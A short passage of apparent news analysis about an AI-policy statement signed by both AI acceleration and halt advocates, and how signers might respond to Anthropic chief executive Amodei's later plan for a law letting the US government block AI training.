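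The statement did not keep investors away, and it doesn't ask for a law or mention a halt. That helps explain why its signers include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, as well as advocates of a halt. Halt advocates usually worry about lending their names to companies, and here they signed alongside people who want the opposite of a halt. The risk was fairly small, because their own demands are well known and nobody is likely to think that Soares now agrees with Verdon.

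Amodei published his plan for a law 12 days later. Signing the statement did not commit anyone to oppose that plan, which would let the American government block training, a power that California and New York had left out of their laws. But the signers also accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", so they would have to explain why they supported a bill that its chief executive had outlined. If such a bill reaches Congress, they could support the clause on blocking training, which Anthropic could not cancel by revising its own policy, and still say that the company is unsafe.
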